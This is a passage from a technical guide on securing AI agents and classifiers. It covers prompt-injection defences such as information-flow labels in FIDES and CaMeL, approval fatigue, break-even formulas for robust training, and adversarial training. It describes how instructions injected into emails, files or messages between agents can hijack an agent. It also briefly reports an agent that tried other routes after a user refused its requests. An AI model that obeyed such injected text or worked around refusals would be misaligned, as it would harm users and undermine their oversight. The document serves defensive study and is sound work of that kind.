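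Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because an injected instruction may override a prompt that tells the model not to send mail. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that a company that rents its model from a provider can't change the model, but can still run its own checks on a proposed action before it is executed. David C also supports marking external text as data, which makes injections harder. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction.

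Least privilege takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Least privilege also can't protect a task that requires the dangerous permission, as when an assistant has to send email to answer customers.

### Asking the user to confirm

For those tasks, the software can pause before a consequential action and ask the user for approval. This works only if the user reads the request carefully and understands it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information. For example, a request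 to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test by Anthropic, described in a blog post by Hyrax, is stronger evidence. Human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used its data to justify replacing manual review as the default, so independent tests would be useful. The classifier is also a model, and an attacker could design commands to fool it.

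*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may do so out of fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. The study proposes showing users whether they could undo an action. An operator could go further and ask only about actions that are hard to undo, which would leave users fewer requests to read.

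### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A better design would make many of these requests unnecessary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that restrict what an agent can do. They follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

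In the simplest design, the agent only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to the last order or open the password settings. In another design, the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add another recipient. To collect invoices, an operator can use a separate model to check each file and let it answer only yes or no, so the most a malicious file can do is cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice.

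Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It attaches two labels to every piece of data: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. If the agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the set of permitted readers $R$ follows the rule

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. Similarly, $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are.

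Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails as a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The planner, the language model that chooses the actions, fetches the emails but receives only a placeholder for their text. It passes the placeholder to a second model that has no tools. This model summarizes the emails, and FIDES hides the summary behind another placeholder. The planner then sends the summary to the user without reading it. An instruction injected into the emails might spoil the summary, but it can't make the planner send anything elsewhere.

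Some tasks require the planner to read the hidden text. FIDES allows this but then treats everything the planner decides as untrusted. Before each consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if it would break the operator's policy.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 36 attacker goals. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They measured task completion when there was no attack.

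| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Undefended, plus policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks provide the security, and the placeholders recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. Removing the tools that a task didn't need, a form of least privilege, reduced the successful injections to 20.

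The count of zero successful attacks depends on some favourable conditions. AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that they were not real injections. They also labelled every data field that the benchmark's attackers use as untrusted, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. The policy is meant to block many of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to follow instructions in a file, where FIDES cannot tell a genuine instruction from an injected one. Other failures came from the planner's mistakes, and with a stronger model, o1, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

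The loss of usefulness is smaller with newer models, but it remains. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a related design in which the planner writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. Across groups of cooperating agents and five language models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because adaptive attacks in other research have succeeded against every leading model tested.

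All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed text to another. The first agent handled the text as data but included it in its request, which the second agent treated as trusted instructions. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the measured attack success rate to 0.0% but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points. An operator that connects several protected agents therefore also has to protect the messages between them.

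*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures exaggerate how much these defenses limit an agent. Earlier studies counted only the tasks that a secure agent finished without human approval, but in effect allowed the undefended agent unlimited approvals. Real agents often stop to ask for approval, so this comparison leaves out the human work that an undefended agent requires. The paper's system, PRUDENTIA, adds two features to FIDES. The planner is given the policy and can plan around it, and it can ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

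With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking for any approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential act. Across all completed tasks, PRUDENTIA needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users always give the right answer, which the tests of human reviewers make doubtful. If a user vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction, that instruction becomes trusted too. Designs like FIDES and PRUDENTIA also don't protect against jailbreaks, malicious tool descriptions or the model's ordinary mistakes.

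### Do these measures only move the burden?

These measures may shift the work of security from developers to customers and reviewers, while attackers learn the new rules. The burden on customers depends largely on how many of them a measure affects. Suppose a retailer takes 100,000 orders a month and asks every customer to enter a code sent by phone. If 1% give up and each lost order would have earned $10, the retailer loses $10,000 a month. If it asks for a code on only the riskiest 3% of orders, and the same share of those customers give up, it loses $300. Fraudsters will then try to make their orders look less risky, so the retailer has to keep checking whether it is selecting the right orders.

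Attackers study rules, but some rules remain useful after they become public. A fraudster who knows the daily spending limit still can't take more than that from each account in a day. A list of forbidden phrases, however, loses most of its value once attackers know what is on it. Rules that exempt trusted content can make matters worse, as the antivirus company Cylance found when researchers copied strings from its trusted list into malware. Operators should therefore prefer rules that limit the damage even when attackers know them.

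Robust training can also harm honest customers. It usually lowers the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which can lead it to wrongly block more of their orders or messages.

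## Calculating whether robust training is worth its cost

Once the cheaper protections are in place, the operator can work out whether robust training would save more than it costs. Robust training lowers the losses from attacks but usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which are far more common. If one payment in 2,000 is an attempt to fool a fraud model, the model could misjudge about 2,000 honest payments for each attack it could stop.

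### The break-even rule

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one using five quantities:

- $A$ is the clean accuracy of the ordinary model.
- $z$ is the clean accuracy that robust training loses.
- $p$ is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- $c_a$ is the cost of a successful attack.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its average cost per input is then

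$$C_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p\,c_a .$$

In their equation, the robust model is wrong about attacked inputs exactly as often as about ordinary ones, so its average cost is

$$C_{\text{robust}} = (1-p)(1-A+z)\,c_n + p\,(1-A+z)\,c_a .$$

Robust training breaks even when the two costs are equal. Writing $r = c_a/c_n$ for the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error, and cancelling what the two sides share, leaves $(1-p)z = rp(A-z)$. The largest loss of accuracy the operator can tolerate is therefore

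$$z_{\max} = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p} .$$

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. The formula gives a tolerable accuracy loss of 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks but each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the operator can accept a loss of 8.6 points.

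Ratios that high are plausible. Raff and colleagues say that when a model wrongly approves a loan, the loss can be orders of magnitude larger if the borrower is an attacker. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, voluntarily or under a court order, whereas an attacker may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate.

In the formula, the tolerable loss rises with $A$, so robust training has more to offer when the ordinary model is accurate. Raff and colleagues write the opposite, that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and use this as a reason to expect little from robust models. Under their assumptions, if a model misjudges a third of its ordinary inputs, robust training would still leave it misjudging at least a third of attacked inputs.

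### Partial protection and the cost of training

In practice, some attacks on an ordinary model fail and some on a robust model succeed. Let $s_0$ be the attack success rate against the ordinary model and $s_1$ the rate against the robust one. Let $D$ be the extra cost of robust training over some period, and $N$ the number of inputs the model handles in that period. The average costs become

$$C_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p\,s_0\,c_a$$

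$$C_{\text{robust}} = (1-p)(1-A+z)\,c_n + p\,s_1\,c_a + \frac{D}{N}$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that training pays when

$$p\,c_a\,(s_0-s_1) \;>\; (1-p)\,c_n\,z + \frac{D}{N} .$$

The left side is the attack loss that robust training avoids per input. The right side is the cost of the extra errors on ordinary inputs plus each input's share of the training cost. The ordinary model's accuracy $A$ no longer appears, because the errors it already makes on ordinary inputs cost the same either way.

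Raff and colleagues also add a training cost to their comparison, but the printed equation has two faults. It has a minus sign before the cost of attacks on the robust model where the derivation needs a plus, so that each successful attack would count as a saving. This looks like a misprint, since the result they state for equal error costs, $c_n = D/(Ap-z)$, follows from the version with a plus. The same sign appears in Raff and colleagues' 2023 preprint. (Their simplified equation without training costs has also lost a $z$, again without affecting the result they draw from it.)

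The other fault, which changes the answer, is that $D$ is the cost of training the whole model, while every other term is a cost per input. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and robust training costs $300,000 and lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. If $D$ isn't divided by the number of inputs, an error would have to cost about $67 million for robust training to be worthwhile. Spread over 10 million inputs, training costs 3 cents per input, and an error would have to cost only $6.67.

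Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, had already derived the rule for the case where both kinds of error cost the same and robust training costs nothing extra. An operator should then keep the ordinary model if

$$p \le \frac{z}{z + s_0 - s_1} .$$

Samsinger and colleagues put this threshold at about 17% and 10% for two published sets of results on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They expect the real share of inputs an attacker can influence to be much lower, perhaps 1%, which would rule out robust training for most operators. However, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the 17% threshold falls to about 0.2%.

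The rule also applies to other defences that make a system less useful, such as the CaMeL design for AI agents described in the previous section. If a hijacked task does 1,000 times as much harm as a failed one, CaMeL's average results suggest that it is worth using once attackers target more than about one task in 590. This figure is rough because the researchers measured CaMeL's effects on usefulness and security on different sets of tasks.

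### A worked example

A hypothetical payment company's fraud model checks 10 million payments a year. Attackers make 0.05% of them, or 5,000. A successful attack costs the company $500, and an ordinary error costs $2, mostly in staff time and annoyed customers. Against the current model, 60% of attacks succeed. Robust training would reduce this to 30%, but it would also lower clean accuracy by 2 percentage points and cost an extra $300,000 a year.

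Robust training would prevent 1,500 successful attacks, saving $750,000. It would also cause about 200,000 more errors on ordinary payments, which would cost about $400,000. Training itself costs about $300,000, so the company would come out ahead by about $50,000.

If the company first adds an outside control that halves the number of attacks, such as stricter checks on new accounts, training would avoid only $375,000 but still cost about $700,000. The table shows all four combinations.

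| Measures | Losses from attacks | Cost of robust training | Total, without the cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Robust training | $750,000 | $700,000 | $1,450,000 |
| Outside control | $750,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Both | $375,000 | $700,000 | $1,075,000 |

The outside control alone is the cheapest choice if it costs less than about $700,000 a year. If the company had trained the model first, it might have judged the training a success and never looked for something better. Even after paying for the training, the company would do slightly better to return to the ordinary model once it added the control, because the robust model's extra errors cost $400,000 a year and it would then prevent only $375,000 of losses.

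An outside control may change the success rate of attacks as well as their number. Stricter account checks, for example, tend to deter the least skilled attackers, and those who remain may succeed more often against either model. The company should therefore measure the success rates again after adding the control.

### Which numbers decide the result

In the example without the outside control, a small change in any one input would reverse the decision.

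| Input | Value used | Training stops paying | How well the company can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks | 0.05% | below 0.047% | Poorly |
| Cost of a successful attack | $500 | below $467 | Fairly well, if it has past cases |
| Drop in attack success | 30 points | below 28 points | Roughly, from trials |
| Clean accuracy lost | 2 points | above 2.25 points | Well, from ordinary test data |
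| Cost of an ordinary error | $2 | above $2.25 | Fairly well |
| Extra training cost | $300,000 | above $350,000 | Well, from a quote or a trial run |

The savings are proportional to the share of inputs that are attacks, the cost of a successful attack and the drop in the attack success rate, so a 10% error in any of them changes the savings by $75,000. But the company could easily misjudge the share of attacks by a factor of ten, while it might misjudge the accuracy loss by half a point. If the share were 0.005%, robust training would avoid only $75,000 in losses, and at 0.5% it would avoid $7.5 million. Samsinger and colleagues likewise conclude that the share of inputs an attacker can influence is the most important number in practice.

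Robust training is also more likely to be worth its cost for a large operator, which spreads the training bill over more inputs. With the same rates and 100 million payments a year, training would save $7.5 million and cost about $4.3 million. This helps explain why companies that supply models to many customers have a stronger case for robust training. But if the additional ordinary errors alone cost more than the prevented attacks would have, no volume will make training worthwhile.

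### Estimating the share of attacks

Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, with careful labelling of each one, whether or not the operator expects attacks. This puts a probable ceiling on the share of attacks even if the audit finds none. If the true share is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen inputs contain no attack is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

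$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ clean audits, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of attacks is no higher than this. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

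The payment company would need 6,000 audits with no attacks found to bound the share of attacks at 0.05%. At five minutes each, the audits would take 500 hours and cost $20,000 at $40 an hour, which is reasonable before a decision about $300,000. A bound of 0.005% would take 60,000 audits and cost $200,000. If one of the 6,000 audits revealed an attack, the bound would rise to about 0.08%.

Meta uses this kind of sampling to estimate how often people on Facebook and Instagram see content that breaks its rules. Reviewers label a sample of views by hand. For very rare violations, the company reports only an upper limit, and its explanation gives 0.04% for terrorist propaganda as an example. Because reviewers make mistakes, two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

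Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and an operator can do the same. If 5% of payments come from new accounts, auditing 6,000 of those payments and finding no attacks would bound attacks through new accounts at 0.0025% of all payments. The other 95% of payments still need their own audit, since attackers may have taken over older accounts.

User complaints are a poor substitute for an audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) points out that on content platforms, people under-report many harms, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports for reliable statistics. It labels samples with a language model, which is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but an adversarial input that fools the operator's model may also fool the labelling model.

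Human labellers miss attacks too. A customer who has split a large payment into small ones may look honest until someone disputes the charges weeks later. If labellers recognise only half of all attacks, 6,000 clean audits bound the share of attacks at 0.1% instead of 0.05%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of attack, no number of audits can bound its share. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. An operator can check its labellers by mixing known attacks into the sample and counting how many they find.

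The calculation also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate. Fraudsters who discover a trick may use it thousands of times in a week, so 6,000 audits from a quiet month are weak evidence about the rest of the year. Spreading the audits over the year helps, although a short burst of attacks can still fall between audits.

### A ceiling is not a best estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against putting the upper bound straight into the break-even rule as a cautious estimate. Their example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound as a cautious assumption about the test made the disorder look less likely,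 giving Casey a 1.8% chance of having it, compared with 5.3% under their best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

For the payment company, the same habit would make robust training look too attractive. Suppose that before the audit, its staff think the share of attacks is about 0.02%, based on similar services, and give this belief the same weight as having seen one attack in 5,000 payments. After auditing 6,000 payments and finding no attacks, they have in effect seen one attack in 11,000, so their best estimate is about 0.009%. At that rate, training would avoid about $136,000 in losses a year, far less than its cost, compared with $750,000 if they had used the 0.05% ceiling.

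The initial belief affects the answer, so the company should try others. If the staff had started from one attack in 1,000, the estimate after the audit would be one in 7,000, and training would avoid about $214,000 in losses, still too little to justify its cost. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of initial belief matters most when the sample is small. With 167 patients and no bad reactions, starting assumptions that statisticians commonly consider neutral gave upper limits on the reaction rate ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

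The company can still rule out robust training if the training would cost more than it saves even at the ceiling, the highest plausible share of attacks. In the example, about 6,430 audits that find no attacks would lower the ceiling to the break-even share of 0.047%.

### Estimating success rates and costs

To estimate $s_0$ and $s_1$, the operator can ask a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, to attack both models. The team has to use adaptive attacks against the robust model, or the estimate of $s_1$ will be too low.

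Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If 60 of 100 attacks succeed against the ordinary model and 30 of 100 against the robust one, the 95% range for the difference is about 17 to 43 points. For the payment company, this means training might avoid between $420,000 and $1.08 million in losses. Even with 1,000 attempts on each model, the range is about 26 to 34 points, which still includes the break-even value of 28. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same few people tend to resemble each other and may not resemble what criminals do.

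The operator also needs to count attempts consistently. An attacker might send 300 test payments to find one trick that works. If the audit counts all 300 as attacks, the success rate must be the share of the 300 that caused a loss. Combining the audit's count with a red team's success rate for finished attacks would greatly overstate the benefit of training.

Raff and colleagues report that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. That seems high as a general figure. Training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times the computation, so the larger factors imply longer attacks or much bigger networks. The multiplier also matters less for a small model. If ordinary training costs $50, even a thousandfold increase brings it to $50,000. An operator that retrains every quarter pays the training bill four times a year, plus the salaries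 of people who know how to do robust training. Raff and colleagues also report that only 6 of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to robust models.

Some defences also cost more to run. Samsinger and colleagues note that certain methods classify each input many times, which can raise the running cost by orders of magnitude. If a method needs 100 extra passes per input and each pass costs a hundredth of a cent, processing 10 million inputs a year adds $100,000 to the annual cost. The operator should include this in $D$.

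A single figure for $c_a$ can be misleading when attacks differ. Suppose 4,000 of the payment company's 5,000 attacks would cost $125 each and the other 1,000 would cost $2,000. The average is still $500. If training lowers the success rate of the cheap attacks by 37.5 points and does nothing about the expensive ones, the overall rate falls by the same 30 points as before, but the company saves only $187,500. It should therefore calculate the savings for each kind of attack and add them up:

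$$\sum_k p_k\,c_k\,(s_{0,k}-s_{1,k})$$

Here $k$ runs over the kinds of attack. A developer can also use such differences in training. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a method that builds a table of costs into the training objective, so that the network uses less of its capacity to prevent harmless mistakes. The method worked for several kinds of cost table, but only on very small models and against simple attacks.

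### How attackers respond

So far, the calculation has treated the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers adjust to what works. Samsinger and colleagues include the attacker's side in their model. If an attempt costs the attacker $k$, a success brings in $g$ and a failure carries a penalty $f$, attacking is profitable when the success rate $s$ satisfies

$$s > \frac{k+f}{g+f} .$$

For the fraudster in the earlier example, who pays $5 per card number and gains $200 per success, the threshold is 2.5% if failure carries no penalty. Reducing the success rate from 60% to 30% would still leave this fraud very profitable. Samsinger and colleagues expect the threshold to be close to zero in most real cases, so a rational attacker would attack as much as possible whichever model the operator uses.

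A fraudster might even attack more often to make up for the failures. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of attacks before and after training, and both are small, training pays when

$$c_a\,(p_0 s_0 - p_1 s_1) \;>\; c_n\,z + \frac{D}{N} .$$

Attackers would only have to increase their attempts on the payment company from 5,000 to about 5,330 a year to cancel the net benefit of robust training. At 10,000 attempts, they would succeed as many times as before the training. If the training instead drove some attackers to a competitor and attempts fell to 4,000, the company would avoid $900,000 in losses rather than $750,000.

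The current number of attacks can also be misleading if nobody has yet found the model's weakness. An audit may correctly find very few attacks in the month before someone publishes a method that works 60% of the time. The company should instead use the number of attacks it expects once such a method is known, and work out in advance how many attacks would change its decision.

Training combines well with measures that make attempts more expensive. If training cuts the fraudster's success rate from 60% to 30%, the cost per attempt above which the fraud is unprofitable falls from $120 to $60. An identity check that costs $80 to get past would therefore deter this fraudster only if the company also trained the model, a benefit that the company would miss if it calculated the value of each measure separately.

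Preventing all attacks isn't always worth the money. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how much effort to put in. They calculate both the cheapest investment that deters the attacker completely and the investment that is best for the defender overall. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to spend nothing and accept some attacks. The defender in this game pays to find and repair weaknesses, so the results don't apply directly to robust training, but it involves the same choice between preventing all attacks and accepting some.

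### Rare disasters and harms without a price

The average cost of past attacks can be far too low an estimate if a rare, very expensive attack hasn't happened yet. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 successful attacks on the payment company cost $100 and the remaining one costs $4 million. The average is still $500. With 3,000 successful attacks a year, the company has about a 26% chance of at least one $4 million attack. In a year without one, the average cost in its records would be $100, and it would calculate that training avoids only $150,000 in losses.

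Even the correct average doesn't reflect whether the company could survive a $4 million loss. If it couldn't, the company should look directly at the chance of such a loss. Halving the number of successful attacks would reduce that chance from 26% to 14% a year, and the owners have to decide whether the reduction is worth $700,000.

Other harms, such as a child seeing an abusive image or an innocent person losing access to their account, have no agreed price. The severity scores that Bitton and colleagues give to attacks are useful for deciding what to deal with first, but they can't be used in the break-even rule. A score of 8 doesn't measure how many ordinary errors would be worth accepting to prevent the attack.

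The operator can avoid setting a price by solving the rule for the cost at which training breaks even:

$$c_a^{*} = \frac{(1-p)\,c_n\,z + D/N}{p\,(s_0-s_1)}$$

With the numbers from the example, this is $467. A moderation team with the same numbers would only have to decide whether letting one abusive image through is worse than losing $467, and most people could answer that without agreeing on an exact figure for the harm. The decision is harder when the ordinary errors also harm people, such as 200,000 more deleted posts a year. The team can then compare the two harms directly, since robust training would lead to about 133 more legitimate posts being deleted for each abusive image stopped.

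An operator's accounts may also leave out costs that fall on others. If a bank makes its customers bear the losses from fraud, a successful attack costs the bank very little, and robust training will look like a waste of money. Similarly, a company that supplies a malware detector doesn't pay for the damage to its customers' computers. The rule gives a sensible answer for society only if the operator includes those losses.

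### When to plan for the worst case

Expected cost is a poor guide when a single successful attack could destroy the organisation or kill someone, or when nobody can say whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in ten thousand. In these cases, the operator can identify the worst credible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is most bearable.

The calculation often favours an alternative to robust training. If a successful attack would cost $4 million, training makes that loss less likely but doesn't reduce its size. Limiting each payment that the model can approve by itself to $50,000 caps the loss from a single payment at that amount, however good the attacker is. Removing an AI agent's permission to delete files has a similar effect. Where no such limit is possible, the operator may have to leave the decision to a person or do without the model.

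A worst-case analysis, unlike an expected-cost one, can reasonably assume a skilled attacker who knows the defence and chooses the worst moment. Mixing such assumptions into the break-even rule produces a number that is neither an average nor an upper limit, which is why Winkler and colleagues object to cautious inputs. An operator unsure which analysis to use can do both, first capping the losses it couldn't survive and then using the break-even rule to decide whether robust training is a good way to reduce the rest.

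## How to carry out and test robust training

Robust training is most likely to be worthwhile where cheaper protections don't work. Rate limits and hidden scores, for example, don't help against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can prepare the whole attack in private, as can happen when an antivirus company installs its detector on customers' computers. The case for training is also stronger when a single successful attack can cause a large loss that the operator can't cap, or when no independent check is possible. A bank can phone a customer about an odd payment, but a filter for live video must decide in a fraction of a second, with no time for anyone to confirm the result. Finally, training is more likely to be worthwhile when the model is itself the security control, like a malware detector or a classifier that decides whether a chatbot's answer is safe to show, because attackers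 then have to defeat the model to get what they want.

### Adversarial training step by step

The developer begins by writing down what the attacker may change. For photographs, this is usually a limit on how much each colour value can change, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a fraud model, it is a list of fields the attacker can alter, with a range for each. The list would include the amount of a payment but not the age of the account. If the limit is too small, it leaves out real attacks. If it is too large, the model loses accuracy by resisting changes that nobody could make, or learns wrong answers from examples such as a 3 that has been changed into an 8 but is still labelled 3.

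The developer then attacks every training batch, usually with PGD. PGD starts each example at a random point within the limit and takes, say, ten steps of size 2. These steps can cover a distance of 20, and the permitted range is only 16 wide, so the attack can reach either edge from any starting point. When the inputs are programs, the developer chooses among edits that keep the file working, such as adding unused data at the end.

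Training only on attacked examples tends to cost clean accuracy, so the developer can mix in unaltered ones:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)$$

Here $\delta^{*}$ is the change the attack found, and $w$ is a weight between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (attacked examples only). Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied a trade-off setting of this kind for two networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising it lowered both networks' clean accuracy and increased their accuracy on attacked inputs (robust accuracy).

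The last checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from a training run is not always the best, because the model may keep improving on the training attacks while getting worse on new ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, then tests it against several other attacks. This works for comparing research methods, but an operator also has to consider accuracy on clean inputs, and can weigh the two by how much harm errors on clean and attacked inputs would do.

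The payment company from the previous section loses about $200,000 a year for each percentage point drop in clean accuracy and $25,000 for each point increase in the attack success rate. It should therefore give up a point of clean accuracy only if this lowers the attack success rate by more than eight points. The table compares three hypothetical checkpoints from one training run.

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success rate | Cost of extra errors | Losses from attacks | Total |
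|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 point | 40% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Middle | 2 points | 30% | $400,000 | $750,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Late | 3.5 points | 25% | $700,000 | $625,000 | $1,325,000 |

The late checkpoint resists attacks best but costs the most overall.

The final test needs data that the developer did not use to train or select the model, and attacks other than the one used in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model trained on examples from one attack can overfit to that type of attack. The usual test for image models is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses it.

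### How attack steps multiply the cost

Each attack step runs the model forwards to compute the error and backwards to compute the gradient, which is about as much work as an ordinary training step. An attack of $k$ steps therefore multiplies the cost of training by about $k+1$. If an ordinary run costs $2,000, training costs about $22,000 against a ten-step attack and about $82,000 against a 40-step attack. Trying five values of $w$ with the ten-step attack would cost about $110,000.

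A developer can reduce the compute needed for robust training by starting with ordinary training and adding the attack later. If only the last fifth of the run uses a ten-step attack, the run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Using fewer attack steps also saves compute, but the model may then learn to defeat only a weak attack. Either method may reduce robustness, so the developer has to test the resulting model as strictly as any other.

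### How much accuracy to expect

Research papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 models on RobustBench, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, including the clean accuracy lost. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

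| Images | Attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

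The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison at the 8/255 limit has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. The accuracy under attack is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published the accuracy of the exact network under ordinary training. With exact matches only, the average loss of accuracy ranges from 4 to 14 points across the four rows. Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary model of any design, which gives much larger gaps, such as 17.9 points on ImageNet. An operator should compare a robust model with the ordinary model it would otherwise deploy.

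A loss of 7.6 points would cost the payment company about $1.5 million a year, as much as it loses to all attacks. Results on photographs may not carry over to payments, so the company needs a trial run on its own data to find its own figure. MixedNUTS, the robust CIFAR-10 model with the highest clean accuracy under the 8/255 limit, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### Randomised smoothing

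Randomised smoothing takes a vote among the model's answers to many noisy copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a vote can withstand. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives the winning answer with probability $p_A$, which is more than one half. Then no change smaller than

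$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in straight-line distance can alter the result. $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $t$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

The guarantee works because an attacker who moves the input a distance $d$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. At worst, the probability of the winning answer falls to

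$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

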